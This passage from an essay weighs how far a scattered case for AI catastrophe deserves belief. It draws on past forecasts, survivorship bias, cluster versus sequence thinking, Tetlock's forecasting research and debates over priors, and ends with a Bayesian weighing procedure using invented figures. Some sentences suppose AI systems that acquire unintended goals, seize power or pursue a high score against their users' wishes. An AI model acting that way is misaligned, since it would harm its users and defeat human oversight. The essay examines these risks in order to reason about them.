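Ehrlich and Russell both went wrong about how people would respond to a danger, whereas the other three conclusions were mainly about nature. That difference may matter, because publishing a forecast can change what people do but not how nature works. But the shrinking Earth was a theory about nature too, and it was false. The case for an AI catastrophe needs both kinds of claim. Researchers can investigate what training does to a system's goals much as chemists investigated chlorine, while forecasts of how governments will react are closer to Ehrlich's.

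How broadly someone states a conclusion also affects the group it falls into. It is true that the continents move, but false that they plough through the ocean floor at ten metres a year. If Ehrlich had claimed only that population growth would have to slow, he would now look perceptive. His forecast gave a number of deaths and a date, which made it more useful but much easier to get wrong. Defenders of the AI forecasts who cite Wegener usually mean his broad conclusion, while critics who cite Ehrlich mean his narrow one.

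### Five famous cases

Three of these five cases turned out right, but five cases are too few to put the success rate at 60%. Even if someone had drawn them at random, the true rate could easily be anything from about 15% to 95%. They are also far from random, because people remember Galileo's argument from the tides only because he was right that the Earth moves, and hardly anyone collects bad arguments for forgotten theories. Suppose that ten of 1,000 badly argued theories were true, and that historians remember six of the true ones and four of the false. The famous cases would then suggest a success rate of 60% when the real rate was 1%. The bias can also run the other way, as when critics of a new warning recall only Ehrlich and people who expected the world to end on a specific date.

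To measure how often theories and warnings based on faulty arguments turn out to be right, a researcher would need to list them before the results were known, using a set rule for which arguments count as faulty. The researcher would also need to decide what belongs on the list, since two of the five cases here are theories about the Earth that predict no disaster. Of the three warnings, one was right, one was wrong and one is disputed.

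### Missing witnesses and averted disasters

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody survives to record it. Every generation that looks back will therefore find that all such forecasts have failed, whether the dangers were large or small.

The same thing distorts any attempt to score Russell's forecast. Imagine 100 possible histories after 1950. Everyone dies in 40 of them, civilisation collapses in 20, a world government forms in 20, and something he hadn't foreseen happens in the other 20. His forecast is right in 80. But people still have universities and newspapers in which to discuss him in only the last two groups, and he looks wrong in half of those 40 histories.

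Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low. Some argue that they may not, because they couldn't have observed anything else. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that they may. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than it seems to, because many possible wars would have left plenty of people alive to notice. It hardly matters for the famines Ehrlich predicted, which would have left billions of people alive.

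Averted disasters also distort the record by making sound warnings look like false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are about real dangers and people act in time on 30 of those. Only ten disasters follow, so the record seems to contain 90 false alarms when there were really 60. The ozone warning could easily have been mistaken for a false alarm, because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFCs and the worst ozone losses never came. People can still tell the danger was real because scientists measured the chlorine and saw the hole. Zafar (2016), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, notes that the hole will recur for decades despite the treaty's success, since the gases last so long.

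Someone whose forecast fails may say that the warning prevented the disaster. Ehrlich can't easily say so, because he wrote that mass starvation would come despite any crash programme, and plant breeders had begun work on the new wheat more than twenty years before his book. Russell has a better claim, because fear of nuclear war probably made leaders more careful, and he did a lot to spread that fear. But if so, careful leaders got through the century without a world government, which he had thought almost impossible.

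## How much confidence a scattered case can carry

### One chain of guesses or several perspectives

We can't learn from the famous cases how often badly argued warnings come true, so anyone deciding how far to trust the AI forecasts has to weigh the arguments directly. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared two ways of doing this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the question, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows, much as Carlsmith did with his six steps. In cluster thinking, the person considers several perspectives, such as expert opinion and the record of similar cases, and gives more weight to the conclusions of those that deserve more trust.

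Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker multiplies a tiny chance of success by an enormous number of future lives. She then cuts the result by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. The cuts together divide the estimate by 8,000, but it is still high enough for her to choose the space charity. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point for the space charity. He counts expert opinion, the better organisation and the better record as points for the vaccine charity, so he chooses that one.

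The results differ because Karnofsky limits how much influence an uncertain perspective can have, whatever it implies about the stakes. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another, he gives it no more weight than if it implied the cause was only ten times as important. He also wants firmer support for stranger conclusions.

The mathematician who recommended combining many weak arguments had worked for GiveWell. Applying this method to a scattered case requires perspectives that are really different from one another, including those that point the other way. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment that someone who has two models, adds a slight variation of the first and treats all three equally will move towards the first model after learning almost nothing.

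The main objection to cluster thinking is that its assumptions are hard to see. Critics of Carlsmith can point to the step they reject, but they can't easily argue with someone's overall sense of how several perspectives balance. Karnofsky accepts this. He says he has sometimes seen intelligent cluster thinkers give a single, rather unconvincing reason for a belief, and he suspects that some of them were weighing many other reasons that are hard to describe. Helen Toner commented that this looks very much like rationalisation. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart and said he often mistakes one for the other. Nick Beckstead, also commenting, worried that he might rationalise in this way himself, because if he had ten arguments and lost one, he could always say he had nine left. His remedy, a good one for anyone with a scattered case, was to re-examine the other nine whenever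 one is seriously weakened.

Limiting the weight of uncertain perspectives can also lead people to neglect what matters most. Robert Wiblin imagined scientists discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than people had thought. If "space is huge" already had the top score of five out of five, the discovery would change nothing. He suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes than sequence thinkers, but make them where the most is at stake. Beckstead similarly wanted a method that would let one uncertain but very important consideration, such as a possible nuclear meltdown, outweigh several trivial ones. Karnofsky answered that the limit is strict only for extremely uncertain arguments, and that a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high. By that standard, much depends on how well people have investigated the danger from AI. Karnofsky says he once gave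 too little weight to the leading worries about global catastrophe because he underestimated how much work had gone into them.

Karnofsky also published a rough formula that weights each model's estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Beckstead tried it on one model that puts the value of an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The combined estimate is about 1,089, although the second model practically rules out anything below 9,000. Karnofsky defended this result, but Cotton-Barratt's view seems better. He thinks that when two confident models disagree so much, one of them is probably badly wrong. Someone who can't tell which of two models is right, one implying doom and the other safety, may reasonably settle on a middling probability. But that probability reflects their ignorance, and one good experiment could change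 it a lot.

Karnofsky claims only that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccine charity without working out how likely space colonisation is. Someone could likewise decide that governments should prepare for an AI catastrophe without estimating how likely it is.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Karnofsky partly relied on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over about 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas, some of them conflicting. On a typical question, an expert divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election.

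The foxes did better than the hedgehogs. Events they called 10% likely happened closer to 10% of the time, and they were better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Comparing the best foxes with the worst hedgehogs exaggerates the usual difference, and even 20% isn't much. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts as a whole barely beat someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and did worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue.

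The foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, moving about 59% as far as Bayes' theorem required, while the hedgehogs moved 19%.

Tetlock's foxes took account of considerations that conflicted with their forecasts, whereas a hedgehog can easily produce twelve arguments from one big idea. Someone with a dozen arguments for an AI catastrophe therefore isn't necessarily a fox. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs had many different ideologies and their extreme mistakes cancelled out. Averaging wouldn't cancel the mistakes of a movement whose members all err in the same direction.

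Foxes also gave too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and then asked for the probability of many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' was 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Open-minded people may therefore be especially likely to overestimate a danger after hearing many stories about how it could happen.

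These questions were mostly about ordinary politics within the next five years. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) describes a discussion in which the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs. He argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as what a large stimulus would do to the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is also conditional, since it concerns what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. But they have no earlier superintelligence to use for comparison, as economists have earlier stimulus programs.

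Longer forecasts can sometimes succeed. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Specialists averaged 0.034 on which countries would get nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the others, but they did no better than the others on changes to borders. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance.

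Their question about nuclear war is closer to the AI case. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave 40% and 42% for the next hundred years, so knowing which group had the better record hardly helps us judge the longer forecast. Tetlock and colleagues add that if a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else.

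A forecasting tournament that included questions about AI produced a similar result. In 2022, 169 experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risks from threats to humanity and answered many shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the first 38 shorter-term questions to be settled and found no correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The forecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so that early, and the experts 8.6%. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the forecasters 9.7%.

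*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were also the more worried group, especially about AI. Their better record on AI progress is a reason to trust them more about AI's future abilities, though not about its goals. Tetlock's research mainly supports habits, such as looking for opposing considerations and revising a forecast enough after a surprise, and can't establish whose estimate of AI catastrophe is right.

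### The disputed starting point

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who make strong claims about humanity's future bear the burden of proof. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025) discusses several such claims, including that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. He argues that these claims are implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that their supporters haven't offered enough evidence to change that. In his view, the prior odds are low and the combined likelihood ratio is too low to make up for them.

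Some of his opponents reply that the claims need only a small probability to matter. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, so critics would have to show that the chance is vanishingly small. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, and objects that it assigns a probability without arguing for it. Anyone can name a possibility with enormous stakes. One person might imagine a dictator called Carol who tortures everybody for a very long time, and another might imagine a benevolent ruler called Darryl. Comparing how plausible such stories are takes evidence, and thinking up more of them doesn't help.

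He adds that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, since so many of them exclude one another. His main target is the claim that existential risk is now 10% to 20% a century, will soon fall ten-thousandfold or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Each part makes the whole claim less likely. Using the gambit repeatedly also shrinks the probability quickly, because someone who answers three independent objections by claiming a 1% chance of being right about each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right about all three.

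Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how averages work, and that he had already made an exception for possibilities cancelled by opposite ones. He objected that Thorstad had called the evidence for falling risk "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. A commenter thought that both men understood the arithmetic but disagreed about whether the probability was very low. That seems right, so the prior is part of the dispute.

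Thorstad's reasoning works best against detailed claims. If there are 1,000 rival stories about the next century, their average probability can't exceed 0.1%. But "AI causes an existential catastrophe" could be true in five of those stories or in 300, so counting stories doesn't settle the prior unless people agree on how to divide up the future.

Counting past cases has the same problem. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something happens next time as (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of trials + 2). Someone who counts 100 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. Someone who counts 1,000 gets about 0.1%. Someone else may think the right comparison is a more capable species meeting a less capable one, and start with a far higher estimate. Thorstad is right to ask for evidence, but his opponents can fairly ask him to defend his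 starting point too.

### When convincing arguments are no guide

Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that some readers should keep their prior even when they can't fault the arguments against it. He read Velikovsky's history, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and believed each in turn. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who all seemed to have practically proved theories that contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

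Readers can apply the same test to a scattered case. If someone finds three incompatible accounts of what training does to AI systems equally convincing, they have been convinced by at least two false ones. Their feeling of conviction is then poor evidence. Suppose a reader finds 80% of the true arguments in a field convincing, and 70% of the false ones. A convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises a 10% estimate to only 11.3%. (The test doesn't apply to accounts that merely describe different routes, since a flood and a rusting cable can both threaten the same bridge.)

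Alexander's rule is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree about existential risk. A reader who ignores all the arguments still needs a prior, and has to ignore the persuasive arguments for safety too. Alexander also sees a drawback to the rule. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that a universally held belief is wrong. His rule is therefore reasonable for a busy outsider, but it would be a bad one for the whole field to follow.

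### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have no sound way to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can count small impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past cases and no such theory, so they must rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

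Narayanan and Kapoor also think a good record on other questions can't show that someone estimates tiny risks well. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens. That figure assumes the two forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, the number falls to about 100,000 by a rough calculation, and only about 1,000 of those concern events with a chance below 1%. So researchers could detect this fault in principle, though they would still learn little about how well someone estimates the risk of an event as unusual as human extinction.

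They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They have no objection to governments using forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, and they favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the existential risk were negligible.

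Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase the risk. He thought policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Calling a risk negligible is a rough estimate too, and a government that ignores every estimate still acts as if the risk were below some level. The argument about freedom is stronger, because a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, and "some experts say 10%" is a weak explanation. But governments often act on disputed risks, and the more a policy restricts people, the stronger the explanation should be.

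Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. Climate scientists can forecast warming on the assumption that nobody tries to prevent it, but it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI, since companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. A more modest conclusion is that a government should ask how much a particular policy would change the risk, which a bare figure of 10% doesn't show.

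### Three levels of confidence

Much of this disagreement shrinks once people say what they want the confidence for. A danger can be worth investigating, likely enough to justify precautions, or nearly certain, and a scattered case can support the first conclusion much more easily than the last.

A danger is worth investigating if there is one reasonable argument for it and some way to learn more. Karnofsky thinks new ideas are usually flawed but often contain something important, so he would back one that is probably wrong if that helps people test and improve it and doesn't crowd out a more promising idea. Thorstad's dictator Carol fails even this test, because there is no evidence for her and nothing to study. The AI forecasts pass easily, since researchers can already test whether training gives systems aims that nobody intended. More arguments for the same conclusion hardly affect whether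 a danger is worth investigating, though they can help researchers decide what to test.

Precautions need more, but they don't need the catastrophe to be likely. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of catastrophe × share of that risk the precaution removes × harm of the catastrophe > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a precaution against it, and the precaution would remove a fifth of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%, or 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000). Someone who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe, and so a 98% chance of avoiding it, should therefore support the precaution. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, compare this to wearing a bicycle helmet. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for that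 distance.

Helmets have measured benefits, though, and the benefits of a precaution against AI may be harder to estimate than the danger. Such a precaution can also do harm. If the precaution above had a 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, for example by helping a small group seize power, it would be worth taking only if the probability of the original catastrophe were above 3%. Without that side effect, raising the harm from 1,000 to a billion would make almost any probability high enough to justify the precaution, which is how people arrive at Pascal's wager. But the harm from the side effect would increase by the same factor.

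A scattered case best supports precautions that work against several routes to catastrophe, such as independent tests of new models, security against theft, and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. A precaution that helps against only one route needs evidence for that route. Costly and irreversible measures also need more evidence, because a mistake is harder to undo.

Some critics accept part of this. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) demands rigorous scientific evidence before drastic action on AI, but supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of the general emergency planning that Finland already does. A commenter replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and that people should choose the best option given the evidence they have. The essayist answered that money spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. This is a fair point,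 though it is weaker for cheap tests than for expensive programmes.

Near certainty is much harder to justify. To reach 99% from a prior of 10%, someone needs a combined likelihood ratio of 891, and from 50% they need 99. Suppose that if the danger weren't real, a clever and worried community would still have a 20% chance of producing an equally good case because of a shared mistake. The ratio then can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, however many arguments the case contains. That would raise 10% to at most 36%, and 50% to at most 83%. Higher confidence would require evidence that the shared mistake couldn't have produced, such as experiments in which dangerous goals keep appearing under different training methods and in different laboratories. It would also require good reasons to think people won't correct the systems in time.

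### A way to weigh the arguments

Readers who want to weigh the AI case for themselves could proceed as follows:

1. Group the arguments by what would have to go wrong for them to fail. Arguments that share a doubtful premise, a method or an original author belong together. Ten descriptions of how AI might seize power add little if they all assume the same thing about its goals.
2. Estimate one likelihood ratio for each group, given the groups already counted. How much more likely would such arguments be if the danger were real? Give a low and a high figure as well as a best guess. Expert opinion should count only for what it adds to the arguments the experts have published.
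3. Do the same for the other side, preferably after asking someone who holds that view which arguments they consider best.
4. Write down predictions for the next year or two, with a probability for each if the forecast of catastrophe is right and another if it is wrong. Leave out any prediction that both sides consider equally likely.
5. Multiply the ratios and apply the result to several priors, including one that an intelligent opponent would choose.

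The table gives invented figures for the second and third steps.

| Group of arguments | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training produces unintended goals | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Competition and misuse | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Concern among experts | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Earlier technologies became safer through repair | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Present systems mostly behave well | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
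| All together | 0.46 | 2.3 | 14.4 |

The low and high totals assume that the reader errs in the same direction every time, which is plausible for someone who began with a strong opinion. Applying them to four priors gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Prior | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 2.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 20% | 62% |
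| 50% | 32% | 70% | 94% |

None of the twelve results is near certainty, but nine are above 0.5%, the level at which the precaution without side effects was worth taking. Seven are also above the 3% needed for the precaution that might cause another disaster. The three results below 0.5% all start from a prior of 1% or less. Someone with a prior that low who argues against the precaution without side effects should therefore be ready to defend the prior, and anyone trying to persuade them should find out why it is so low before offering another argument.

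The predictions in the fourth step can then change the result. Suppose someone who puts the danger at 20% considers whether independent testers will find that most new models pursue a high score against their users' wishes. She gives this finding a 60% chance if the danger is real and 30% if it isn't. If it happens, the ratio is 2 and she should move to 33%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57, and she should move to 12.5%. If she were one of Tetlock's hedgehogs and moved only 19% of the required distance after the first result, she would stop at about 22.5%. She would at least notice that she had moved too little if she had written down 33% beforehand.
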